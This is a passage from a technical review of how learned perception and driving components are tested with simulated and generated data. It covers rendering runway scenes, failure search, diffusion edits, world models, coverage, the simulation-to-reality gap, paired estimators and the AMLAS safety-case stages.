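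*Fail2Drive* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole journeys. It pairs familiar routes in CARLA with altered versions, so testers can measure how much the alteration affects the driving software.

### Rendering scenes from a description

A simulator can supply the correct answer along with the image, because its software has the position of every object. The input to the second runway generator is a text file with the image size, the camera's field of view and a list of aircraft positions, attitudes, dates and times. Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator can all render this file.

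The labels come from geometry. The software converts the position of each runway corner into the camera's coordinates and projects it onto the image. For an object directly ahead at distance *Z*, a width *X* occupies

$$\frac{W}{2\tan(\theta/2)} \cdot \frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels, where *W* is the image width in pixels and θ is the field of view. With 1,024 pixels and 60 degrees, the first factor is about 887. A runway 45 metres wide is therefore only 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres but about 143 pixels wide at 280 metres. If its recorded position is wrong by 3 metres, the label is off by less than half a pixel at the far end and by almost 10 pixels at the near end.

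Public runway coordinates often contain errors of a few metres, and the five tools do not place the same runway in exactly the same spot. Bougacha and colleagues therefore measure the corners separately for each tool:

1. Place a virtual camera above the start of the runway, looking straight down.
2. Discard images in which the runway or its markings are not properly visible.
3. Find the corners with a network trained on 500 hand-labelled images.
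4. Convert the corners' pixel positions back into geographical coordinates.

A mistake in step 3 would shift the label in every image of that runway rendered with that tool, so labelling errors would not be independent. Rendering takes 15 to 40 hours per tool, but labelling all its images then takes a few minutes.

The plan was to produce 30 images of each of about 980 runways with every tool, or roughly 147,000 in total. About 110,000 remained after the team removed unsuitable images, such as those taken from inside a hillside or with missing or badly degraded runway markings. The degraded markings were artefacts of the virtual globes, but real markings also wear away, so removing these images may have made the dataset easier than reality in one respect.

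Each tool also has a recognisable visual style. A detector trained only on X-Plane images performed well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other tools. A test set from a single tool therefore partly measures how closely the detector's training images match that tool's rendering.

Even with precise geometry, the right answer can be unclear. At an airport with several runways, the detector should report those that the aircraft is in a position to land on. Bougacha and colleagues also label runways for which the aircraft is slightly outside the permitted range. Average precision measures how well a detector finds runways without false alarms. On the same images, one of their detectors has an average precision of 0.87 if these borderline runways count as errors and 0.97 if they count as correct.

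One proposed metric counts whichever borderline runways give the detector the best score. By definition, this score can never be lower than the score without borderline runways. For one detector, however, the published value falls from 0.697 to 0.688 on a stricter version of average precision, so the calculation seems to differ from the definition. The metric may be useful for comparing detectors, but it is unsuitable for checking a failure budget because it chooses the correct answers after seeing the detector's outputs.

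### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for likely sequences of disturbances, and other search methods adjust the scenario itself. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use a genetic algorithm, which works like selective breeding. One of their scenarios tests emergency braking for a pedestrian who crosses the road:

1. Describe each test by the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross.
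2. Simulate 20 different tests and calculate how close each came to a failure.
3. Combine and slightly alter the most dangerous tests to create the next 20.
4. Repeat until the time runs out.

The output is a list of failed tests. The oracle counts a test as a failure if the car is still moving when it comes within a set distance of the pedestrian. It needs no human labels, but it makes no distinction between a car that creeps past the pedestrian and one that hits the pedestrian at speed.

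To save time, Sorokin and colleagues combine a realistic simulator with a simple one. They first run a set of scenarios in both and train a classifier to predict when the two will agree on whether a test fails. During the search, they use the simple simulator if the classifier predicts agreement and the realistic one otherwise. The table shows averages over six three-hour searches of the braking scenario. Another method in the comparison replaces some simulations with predictions from a regression model.

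| Search method | Tests | Failures confirmed in the realistic simulator | Share of tests that failed | Groups of similar failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 663 | 17 | 3% | 23% |
| Realistic simulator only | 360 | 76 | 21% | 60% |
| Regression model | 310 | 164 | 53% | 11% |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 60% | 94% |

As with adaptive stress testing, the share of failed tests depends on the search method, and it ranged from 3% to 60% for the same software in the same scenario. The number of failures is also a poor measure of how varied they are. The search with the regression model found twice as many failures as the search with the realistic simulator alone, but they belonged to far fewer groups.

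The full study took more than 27,000 simulations and about 480 hours on one computer. SimFusion found a failure every 44 seconds on average, or every 62 seconds if the 7.4 hours spent collecting data for the classifier are spread over all six searches. If a team ran only one search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds for the realistic simulator alone. The method therefore saves time only if the team can reuse the classifier, which may not be possible after a major update to the driving software.

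Tests that pass in the simple simulator are weak evidence. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of them in the realistic simulator, 20% failed in the braking scenario and 16% in a motorway scenario. The braking failures are unsurprising because the simple simulator gives the software the true positions of obstacles and so does not test its perception.

Sorokin and colleagues write that when the two simulators disagreed, missed failures were more common than false alarms from the simple simulator, but the precision and recall they report imply the opposite.

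Language models can also steer a search. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim use one model to write scenarios for CARLA in a strict format that the simulator can execute. A second model suggests a new direction when the search stalls.

### Editing and creating images with generative models

Simulated images often look artificial, and building new scenery takes work. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic image in small steps, can edit a scene to follow a written instruction such as "add snow". The input is usually a labelled image, and the output should keep the same label, so the edit is another kind of metamorphic test.

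*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses this approach to restyle images from a driving simulator. It compares editing the whole image from an instruction, repainting only part of it, and repainting followed by a refinement that preserves the outlines of the scene. It excludes changes that would require the car to drive differently, which leaves 52 types of scene. Generating 2,000 images of each type, at 30 steps per image, takes more than three million passes through a network.

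Testers can also use a generator to search for difficult images. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) keeps the pixels of a car and uses a diffusion model to repaint everything around it. The detector's error measure guides the repainting towards surroundings that tend to cause detection errors. The label remains valid because the car has not moved. For a runway detector, testers could keep the runway and repaint the fields and buildings next to it.

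Other methods generate traffic behaviour before they generate images. *Challenger* (2025) starts from the vehicle positions and road map of a real recording, plans a dangerous path for one vehicle, and then renders the scene as video from several cameras. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues train a diffusion model to generate potential failures at a four-way intersection from any starting arrangement of traffic. They report that the model needs only modest computing resources and no external dataset.

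Rendering video takes a lot of computation, particularly if a search has to render every candidate scene. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, avoid this by searching on a map-like view from above. They train a small model to imitate the part of the driving software that plans the car's path, and use it to find scenes in which that software is likely to fail. Training on the resulting scenes reduced the collision rates of two driving systems on a separate safety benchmark, from 28.0% to 12.2% and from 37.5% to 19.2%.

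For one of these systems, 95.9% of the collisions on the benchmark were planning failures that happened even though the software had reliably detected the other road users. Engineers who want to check a detector's failure budget therefore have to establish which component caused each collision, because the detector may have caused almost none of them.

Generative models typically fail by producing an image that does not match the request. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes unrealistic images and models that did not follow the text instruction closely enough. If a tester asks for a pedestrian and the model does not draw one, the image's label is wrong from the start.

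### Learned simulators

A world model is a network trained to predict what happens next from the current situation and an action. A driving world model can predict the next camera image, which allows closed-loop tests without hand-built scenery. In the procedure described in *WorldLens* (2025), the driving software receives generated video and returns a control command. The command changes the vehicle's position, and the world model generates the next image from the new position. The test ends when the vehicle completes its route, hits something or leaves the road.

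Generated images do not record whether a collision happened, so testers need another source for that information. In the DriveArena platform, a conventional traffic simulator moves the vehicles and checks for collisions, while a generative model draws the camera images. The images may not match the simulated traffic. If the model leaves out a car, for example, the driving software may hit that car because it was missing from the images, and the test will count the collision as a failure of the software.

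Learned simulators also sometimes fail to complete a test. Cui, Wu and colleagues (*WM-Cov*, 2026) requested 360 tests from DriveArena, using two driving systems and six descriptions of weather or traffic. They obtained complete results for 174 of the 180 tests of 5 seconds, but only 130 of the 180 tests of 7.5 seconds. One driving system returned no responses in any of its 15 longer tests in ordinary cloudy weather. These results measure whether the platform works, not the safety of either driving system.

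A world model builds each image on its earlier ones, so prediction errors can accumulate. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore tests whether software fails in the same way inside a world model as in a reference simulator or on a physical robot. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the company's world model ranked six versions of its driving software in the same order as vehicle tests did. The correlations, in absolute value, were 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. With only six versions, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99, and even a perfect ranking would not establish how often any version fails.

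World models can also be used to choose tests for a conventional simulator. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests control software that learned by trial and error. It trains a world model on the log of that learning, uses the model to predict how thousands of candidate tests would unfold, and runs the 50 most promising ones in the simulator. Because the simulator confirms every failure, an error in the world model can waste a test but cannot create a false failure.

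In a parking task, an average of 14.5 of the 50 tests revealed new failures, compared with 11.2 for the best competing prediction model and 0.5 for random tests. The first two averages were 21.5 and 17.6 for a simulated humanoid robot, and 12.2 and 6.8 for a small self-driving car. Each figure comes from the best of several search methods, selected after the results were known, and the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant.

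Xu and colleagues also found a problem with the labels that earlier studies used. Those labels came from a log of how the software performed while it was still learning, and the software may later have learned to handle a situation it once failed. When they reran the parking tests with the final version, only 2% of the labels changed, but about 60% of the recorded failures turned into passes.

### When the test itself is wrong

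If a generated image no longer shows a recognisable runway, a detector that finds none has not made a mistake. Testers must therefore check whether generated tests are valid, and the most direct way is to ask people.

*DILLEMA* (2025) edited images with a language model and a diffusion model, then had crowd workers judge whether the edited images still showed the right thing. Only one of 300 images (0.3%) had lost its original label. But among the images that the tested network misclassified, people considered only 82.7% valid, so about one in six apparent failures may be due to the image rather than the network.

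The difference is probably a selection effect. An image that people cannot recognise is also likely to confuse a network, so invalid images are more common among the failures. A search for failures should make this worse, because an invalid image can count as a success.

The rate of invalid images, like the rate of wrong labels, can exceed a strict failure budget. One invalid image in 300 is about 17 times the budget for the No Entry sign component. Testers can reduce the problem by inspecting every apparent failure, which takes much less work than inspecting every image. They would still miss invalid images that the component happened to pass, such as one in which an obstacle has faded away and the component correctly reports a clear road.

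Automatic judges are not yet a good substitute for people. The 2025 survey reports that models that interpret images and text agreed with human judgements only about 70% of the time in three evaluation tasks. If they were only that accurate on images like those in *DILLEMA*, their mistakes would far outnumber the invalid images.

A scenario can also be invalid even if every image in it looks right. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs 12 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so no detector could prevent a collision. *SaFeR* (2026) tries to exclude such cases by estimating which situations still allow a safe escape and restricting the generated traffic to them.

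Conventional simulators produce invalid tests too. Cui and colleagues classified 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, including collisions and hard braking. They judged 690 (57%) to be artefacts. An artefact could be, for example, an emergency stop caused by a gap in the simulator's road map. Another 230 were valid failures of the driving software, and the remaining 299 were valid dangerous situations in which the software did not fail.

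In a check of 141 events, the team's first and reviewed labels agreed completely on which events were artefacts. But across all categories they matched in only 41% of cases, mainly because it was hard to decide whether two failures were duplicates. Reported counts of distinct failures therefore deserve more caution than the distinction between real failures and artefacts.

### Measuring coverage

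For ordinary software, testers can measure how many of the program's statements or branches their tests have executed. An early counterpart for networks was neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. High neuron coverage is easy to achieve and is weak evidence of thorough testing. For example, the one-neuron network max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) from the analysis of failure probabilities gives unsafe outputs, above 0.5, for an eighth of its inputs. A single test with both inputs at 0.6 activates the neuron and gives a safe output of 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. This test achieves 100% neuron coverage without trying any of the unsafe inputs.

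Testers can instead count patterns of active and inactive neurons, but even a small network has far too many patterns to cover. Sahu and Carlan use such patterns more modestly, to look for combinations of features that a dataset lacks.

Coverage of situations is easier to relate to safety. Suppose testers describe an approach to a runway by ten conditions, such as visibility, sun angle and surface, each with four possible values, which gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At 30 seconds per simulation, testing each once would take about a year on one computer.

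Covering every pair of values is much cheaper. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations to cover. A single test covers 45 of them. At least 16 tests are necessary, because any two conditions have 16 combinations, and 28 are enough:

1. Use a standard design that covers every pair among the first five conditions in 16 tests.
2. In each of these tests, give the other five conditions the same values as the first five, in the same order. This covers every pair except those in which a condition and its copy have different values.
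3. Add 12 tests in which the first five conditions all have one value and the other five all have a different one.

Any three conditions have 64 combinations of values, so 28 tests leave at least 36 of them untested. A detector that fails only on a wet runway in low sun with worn markings could easily pass. One test per combination is also too few if the detector fails there only occasionally. If it misses 10% of runways in a certain combination of fog and low sun, testers need 29 independent tests of that combination for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

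Sahu and Carlan measure this type of coverage with a metric called k-projection coverage, where *k* is the number of conditions considered together. Testers can use the metric to find missing combinations, but they have to filter out very unlikely ones, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. The measured coverage also depends on which conditions the testers list. The 110,000 runway images cover a wide range of positions at 260 airports, but they all show good weather, so they don't cover fog.

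With generative models, testers also have to check that they received what they asked for. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with no pedestrian. Cui and colleagues therefore count only the requested situations for which there is a valid test:

$$\text{valid coverage} = \frac{\text{requested situations with a valid test}}{\text{all requested situations}}$$

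Small test sets are sensitive to such losses. DriveArena completed 84% of its tests, and at that rate about four of the 28 tests would be missing. Each test covers 45 pairs of values, so up to 180 of the 720 pairs could remain untested.

Cui and colleagues also compared ways of selecting 100 of the 1,219 simulator events. Selecting for coverage alone gave 58 artefacts and 17 valid failures. Selecting the events with the highest risk scores gave 100 valid failures, but these covered less than half as many situations. Their method, which combines both aims and penalises likely artefacts, selected 99 valid failures and no artefacts, and its coverage was almost the same as the first method's. It depends on recognising artefacts beforehand, which is harder for camera images than for entries in a simulator's log.

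## What results on generated data show about the real world

If a detector misses 0.1% of the pedestrians in generated images, its developers would like to conclude that it will miss 0.1% of real pedestrians. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The generated scenes contain the same kinds of things as real scenes.
2. Each kind of scene is as frequent in the test as in use.
3. The labels are correct.
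4. The detector reacts to a generated image as it would to a real image of the same scene.

When the fourth premise fails, there is a simulation-to-reality gap. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) shows how several premises can fail at once. It concerns a detector for roadside laser scanners, trained on digital twins, which are simulated copies of real sites. The twins contained no walking pedestrians, so a test in them could not have revealed any missed ones. The twins' bounding boxes fitted objects more tightly than those drawn by human annotators. A simulated frame had about 220,000 points and a test frame 50,000, but simulated objects were smaller and sparser than real ones.

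Some of these differences are easy to correct once noticed, but others are harder. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, point out that simulated data often lack the noise and rare events of real data, and that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real conditions. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, also lists lighting, texture and unfamiliar background objects as causes.

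### How far apart two failure rates can be

Let *P* be the distribution of real inputs with their correct labels, and *Q* the distribution of generated inputs with the labels that the generator supplies. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set *A* of labelled inputs:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

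The inputs on which a component fails form one such set, so any component's failure rates on real and generated data can differ by at most this distance.

In the earlier weather example, fog rose from 0.1% to 2% of use and clear weather fell from 95% to 93.1%. The distance between the two mixes is 0.019, so no component's failure rate could change by more than 1.9 percentage points, provided that each condition looks the same in both mixes. The failure rate of the component in the example changed by 0.19 points. The bound is ten times as large because it also covers a component that always fails in fog and never in clear weather.

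The No Entry sign component has a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the distance *d* would have to be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ even if the component never failed on generated data. If a labelled image is equally likely to be real or generated, the best possible classifier for telling which it is succeeds with probability (1 + *d*)/2. At a distance of 2 × 10⁻⁴, it would be right only 50.01% of the time. Measuring one classifier's accuracy to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 96 million images, and a better classifier might still exist.

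In practice, networks often distinguish generated images from real ones easily, so the distance is large and the bound is useless. But the bound covers every conceivable component, including one that fails whenever an image contains a renderer's characteristic noise. A particular detector may be unaffected by that noise, but engineers have to run it on both kinds of image to find out.

### What realism scores measure

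Developers of image generators usually report a realism score instead. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-classification network converts every image into a list of numbers called features. The score compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of these features for the real images (*r*) and the generated ones (*g*):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

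A lower score is better, but a score of zero shows only that the means and covariances agree. The Fréchet Video Distance applies the same idea to video. Other scores compare two versions of one image. PSNR compares pixel values, SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares neural-network features.

FID barely changes when a generator omits a rare condition. Suppose 0.1% of real images show fog, their average features lie at a distance *D* from those of the other images, and the generator never produces fog. The missing fog shifts the overall mean by *D*/1,000, which adds only *D*²/1,000,000 to FID's first term. If the detector fails on 10% of foggy images, tests on the generated images miss a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, half the budget for the No Entry sign. *HanoiWorld* (2026) also cautions that FID and its video version may not reflect physical plausibility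 or relevance to planning.

Image scores give some information about how a component will react to generated images. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) compared detections on real images with detections on images rendered from neural reconstructions of the same scenes. Agreement correlated with all the image scores, most strongly with LPIPS and FID. The quality required depends on the task. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024), every translation model that made simulated images look more real reduced prediction errors for lane keeping, but only one high-quality model reduced them for vehicle detection.

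A realism score can therefore help developers choose between generators, but nobody can convert it into a limit on the difference in failure rates. Agreement between the component's own results on generated and real data is more direct evidence, but relatively few studies examine it in more than one way. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, surveyed 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap in driving tests. Although 94% reported some measurement or validation, only 61 used metrics from more than one of four families: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

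Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where simulation misses a real failure, from false alarms, where a simulated failure does not happen in reality. Equal failure rates can hide both problems, but comparing results test by test exposes them. If 10 of 1,000 tests fail only in reality and 10 others fail only in simulation, the failure rate is 1% in each setting, although no test fails in both. The next version of the software may remove one group of failures and leave the other.

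Engineers can find the cause of a disagreement between simulated and real results by replacing simulated parts of the test with real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) uses a small vehicle and its digital twin to compare full simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual testing, and fully real tests. The comparison separates differences in perception from differences in steering and braking.

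### Measured gaps

The gap between generated and real results can be large even when the generated results are excellent. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) describes an object detector trained only on synthetic images. It missed 1.46% of objects in synthetic images held out from training, but 24.51% in 53,569 real images, about 17 times the rate. Precision, the share of reported objects that were really there, fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%. The developers call this a successful transfer, which is reasonable for a detector trained without real images, but the synthetic miss rate was no use as an estimate of the real one.

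Thales' *Evaluating Synthetic Data’s Effectiveness* (2025) describes a similar problem in acoustic images, where a network has to find targets among seabed clutter. Thales supplies defence systems and has a commercial interest in customers accepting synthetic data. Its team had only 28 real images of targets. To add to these, the team rendered objects in 3D software and used a generative network to imitate the style of real recordings.

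The table gives two scores, both between 0 and 1. The ranking score (the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well the network ranks targets above clutter. The F2 score measures the network's decisions at a chosen alarm threshold and gives missed targets more weight than false alarms.

| Training data | Ranking score, synthetic test | Ranking score, real test | F2, synthetic test | F2, real test |
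|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Real and synthetic | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Real only | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The network trained only on synthetic images ranked real images best of the three but was by far the worst at deciding which ones should trigger an alarm. A likely reason is that its threshold was poorly set for real images. Its validation data were entirely synthetic, so the team presumably had no real images for setting the threshold. Adjusting the threshold may therefore close some of the gap easily, but a test on synthetic images would not have revealed the gap.

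Thales proposes using the difference between the two test scores as an assurance measure. The difference should be close to zero whatever network the testers use. This is a sensible way to check for large mismatches, but a small difference is weak evidence of safety. For example, the network trained on real images has a difference of only 0.03 in the ranking score because it scored poorly on both tests.

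There were also only 28 real targets. Some experiments used 11 of them for training, which left at most 17 originals for validation and testing. With 17 targets, one miss changes the measured detection rate by 6 percentage points. Even finding all 28 would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the network's miss rate was below about 10%. The results are still credible as a warning, because they count against the synthetic data that the company was trying to use.

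### Predicting the gap from the images

If engineers could predict the gap from the images alone, they would need fewer real tests. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, looked for ways to do this using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained classifiers on the real photographs, on the CIFAKE images that Stable Diffusion generated for the same classes, and on images from a second generator, EDM. They tested all the classifiers on 10,000 real photographs.

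The EDM images worked almost as well as real ones, but the CIFAKE images did not, and how far they fell short varied greatly between classes. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for one of the three networks. The last column gives the distance between the centres of the CIFAKE and real images in a two-dimensional map of their features.

| Class | F1 after training on CIFAKE | F1 after training on real images | Distance from real images |
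|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Aeroplane | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Deer | 0.33 | 0.78 | 3.69 |
| Frog | 0.12 | 0.86 | 3.60 |

Larger distances tend to go with larger losses, but the relationship is loose. Deer are slightly further from the real images than frogs, yet their score fell by only 0.45, compared with 0.74 for frogs. The mapping method also distorts distances, so they are at best a rough guide.

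The other promising predictor was the entropy of the brightness values, which measures how varied they are. Differences in entropy between CIFAKE and real images correlated with the loss in F1 at between 0.56 and 0.87 across three networks and three ways of measuring brightness. This consistency is encouraging, but 0.87 was the highest of 135 correlations that Paxton and colleagues calculated, and with only ten classes, its 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.97.

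The experiment suggests that the gap between generated and real images can differ sharply between kinds of object, so testers who find good agreement for cars should not assume the same for pedestrians. Because the experiment concerns training data, it does not measure how misleading a test on CIFAKE images would be.

### One generator for training and testing

Developers who lack real images may use the same generator for training and test data. A network can then learn to rely on features that only the generator produces, and this mistake improves its test score because the test images contain the same features. In the assembly and acoustic examples, the near-perfect scores all came from networks whose training and test images shared a generator. Holding back some of the generated images for testing, as the developers of the assembly detector did, prevents the network from succeeding by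 memorising individual images, but the held-back images still contain the shared features.

The Thales network that learned from both real and synthetic images picked up such features even though it wasn't trained to tell the two kinds apart. Its internal representation of the training images formed four separate groups: real targets, real clutter, synthetic targets and synthetic clutter. On new images, it separated synthetic targets from synthetic clutter clearly, but not real targets from real clutter.

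In another experiment, Paxton and colleagues replaced only the frogs in the CIFAKE training set with real photographs. For the network in the table above, the share of real frogs it recognised rose by 0.91, but its precision for frogs fell by 0.42. They attribute the loss to a disturbed balance between the classes. A more specific explanation is that the network learned to associate the look of a real photograph with frogs, and so labelled other real photographs as frogs. This network would have scored very well on a test set with real frogs and nine generated classes.

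Testing on a second generator can expose part of the problem, as it did for the runway detector trained only on X-Plane images. But different generators can omit the same conditions. For example, none of the five tools produced runway images with fog.

When a generator learns from real recordings, its output also depends on those recordings. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, trained a diffusion model to turn simulator images of two Korean districts into realistic ones. A detector trained on the model's output reached 93% of the average precision of a detector trained on real images from those districts. Although the first detector was trained without real images from the districts, the generator was trained with them. The original dataset split individual frames between training and validation, which can put almost identical images in both sets, so Lim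 and colleagues split it again by whole recordings. Testers also need to keep the recordings used to train a generator separate from those used to check its output.

### Correcting simulation with paired tests

If testers run some scenarios both in reality and in simulation, they can measure the simulator's error and correct for it. The procedure is:

1. Draw scenarios at random from those that the component will meet in use.
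2. Recreate all of them in the simulator and record which ones fail.
3. Choose some of them at random and run those in reality too.
4. Take the simulated failure rate and add the average real-minus-simulated difference in the pairs.

With *N* additional simulations and *n* pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - g_i)$$

Here *g* is 1 if the component fails in simulation, *r* is 1 if it fails in reality, and each is 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, because the simulator's error appears in both terms with opposite signs.

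The benefit depends on how often the simulated and real results disagree. Suppose a component fails in 1% of real tests, testers run 1,000 pairs, and the results disagree in 0.2% of pairs. The standard error from the real tests alone is about 0.31 percentage points. With ample simulation, the paired estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 points. Achieving that with real tests alone would require about five times as many.

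The testers may misjudge this precision, because they expect only two disagreements in 1,000 pairs. They have a 14% chance of seeing none, and the usual formula would then give a standard error of zero for the correction. They need confidence intervals that remain valid in small samples.

Pairing can also make an estimate worse. If the real failure rate were 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the disagreement rate still 0.2%, mostly from false alarms, the variance of the paired estimate would be about ten times that of the real tests alone. The method of control variates avoids this by multiplying the simulated results by a factor that is small when they predict little. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best factor, the variance is

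$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where *F* is the real result, *n* is the number of pairs, *k* is the number of additional simulations and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the example with a 1% failure rate, ρ is about 0.9 if the disagreements fall equally in both directions. Additional simulations soon stop helping, because the variance can never fall below (1 − ρ²) Var(*F*)/*n*.

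### Results with paired estimators

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. Luo and colleagues applied control variates to cars and to a four-legged robot. The table shows how many fewer real tests they needed for the same precision when they also used simulations.

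| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Robot arm, software trained for one task | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Robot arm, general-purpose software | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Same software, easier starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Four-legged robot, speed error | 200 | 0.07 | 0.3% |

The best result comes from a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. It concerns an average distance, which varies on every drive. With 138 pairs and 781 additional simulations, even a perfect simulator could have saved at most 85%. A high correlation for distances does not imply a high correlation for rare crashes.

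For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated result and the commanded speed. This reduced the variance by 6%. They equate the reduction with running 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so it is equivalent to only about 6% more. Their figure also appears to leave out the pairs of simulated and real results used to train the model.

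Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the robot performed as well as possible, so a success rate from simulation alone would have been biased upwards. The paired correction removes this bias if the settings are the same in every simulation. For the software trained on one task, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16, where scores range from 0 to 1. The narrower interval is useful for comparing robots, but it is still 800 times as wide as a failure budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

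They also tested control variates and found that the intervals could become less reliable as they added simulations, because the usual calculation estimates the variance from the pairs, and this estimate can be too low in a small sample. Their own intervals are valid at any sample size, which matters more in a safety argument than a slightly narrower interval. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses prediction-powered inference, with simulated scenes reconstructed by Gaussian splatting.

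*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) takes a different approach. It uses simulated results to determine a bet on the next real result, and gives real results with larger bets more weight in the average. The simulator does not have to resemble reality closely, and the method can use one that is wrong in an informative way. However, the weights can bias the estimate, and the paper proves that the weighted average improves on a plain average only if the reduction in variance exceeds the squared bias. A bias towards low failure rates would be a particular problem in a safety case.

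### Rare failures and unrepresentative scenes

None of these methods removes the need for real tests when the budget is small. If 1,000 pairs produce no disagreement, the failure-free rule still allows a disagreement rate of 0.3%, which is 15 times the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. All of those disagreements could be real failures that the simulator misses. To rule this out, testers would need about 15,000 pairs without such a failure, which is as many real tests as they would need without a simulator. Betting does not help either, because any weighted average of the results is zero if no real test fails.

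The correction also assumes that the simulated scenes follow the real distribution of scenarios. Suppose a simulator reproduces every scene perfectly, but 2% of the additional simulations are foggy when only 0.1% of real use is in fog. The pairs agree, so the correction is zero. For the component in the weather example, the estimate would be 0.34% instead of 0.15%, and more simulations would make it look more precise without reducing the error.

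This assumption is hard to meet in practice. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 real objects for their pairs but took the additional simulated objects from a separate online collection. Their guarantee requires both groups to be samples from one distribution, and removing objects with no real counterpart, as they did, does not ensure this. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often favor interesting or dangerous situations when collecting driving data.

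Reconstructing scenes can narrow the selection further. Lim and colleagues placed recorded drives in their digital twin, replaced each vehicle with the most similar model from a library, and adjusted the position of the simulated sensors until the simulated view matched the recorded one. This produces closely matched pairs of images, but only for drives that stay within the two mapped districts. Because the method reproduces only cars, buses and trucks, the pairs could help correct a vehicle detector's failure rate in those districts, but they couldn't correct for missed pedestrians.

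## The safety case for a learned component compared with conventional practice

A miss rate from tests, real or simulated, is only one piece of evidence in a safety case. An assessor also has to consider where the requirement came from, whether the test data suit it, who ran the tests, and what happens when the developers retrain the network. There are established methods for answering these questions about conventional software. Many of these methods carry over to learned components, but some depend on readable code or a complete specification.

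### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the safety case alongside the component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain it with a network that detects stop signs for an automated car:

1. **Scope.** Developers take the safety requirements from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle and allocate some of them to the component. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in less than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.
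2. **Model requirements.** They translate these into quantities that suit machine learning. Here, the network needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.
3. **Data.** They specify what makes the data relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and create separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
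4. **Training.** They train candidate models, select one and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** A process independent of development tests the model on data that played no part in its development. Formal proof can add evidence where it is feasible.
6. **Deployment.** They test the component on its final hardware and in the whole system, and plan how to monitor it in use.

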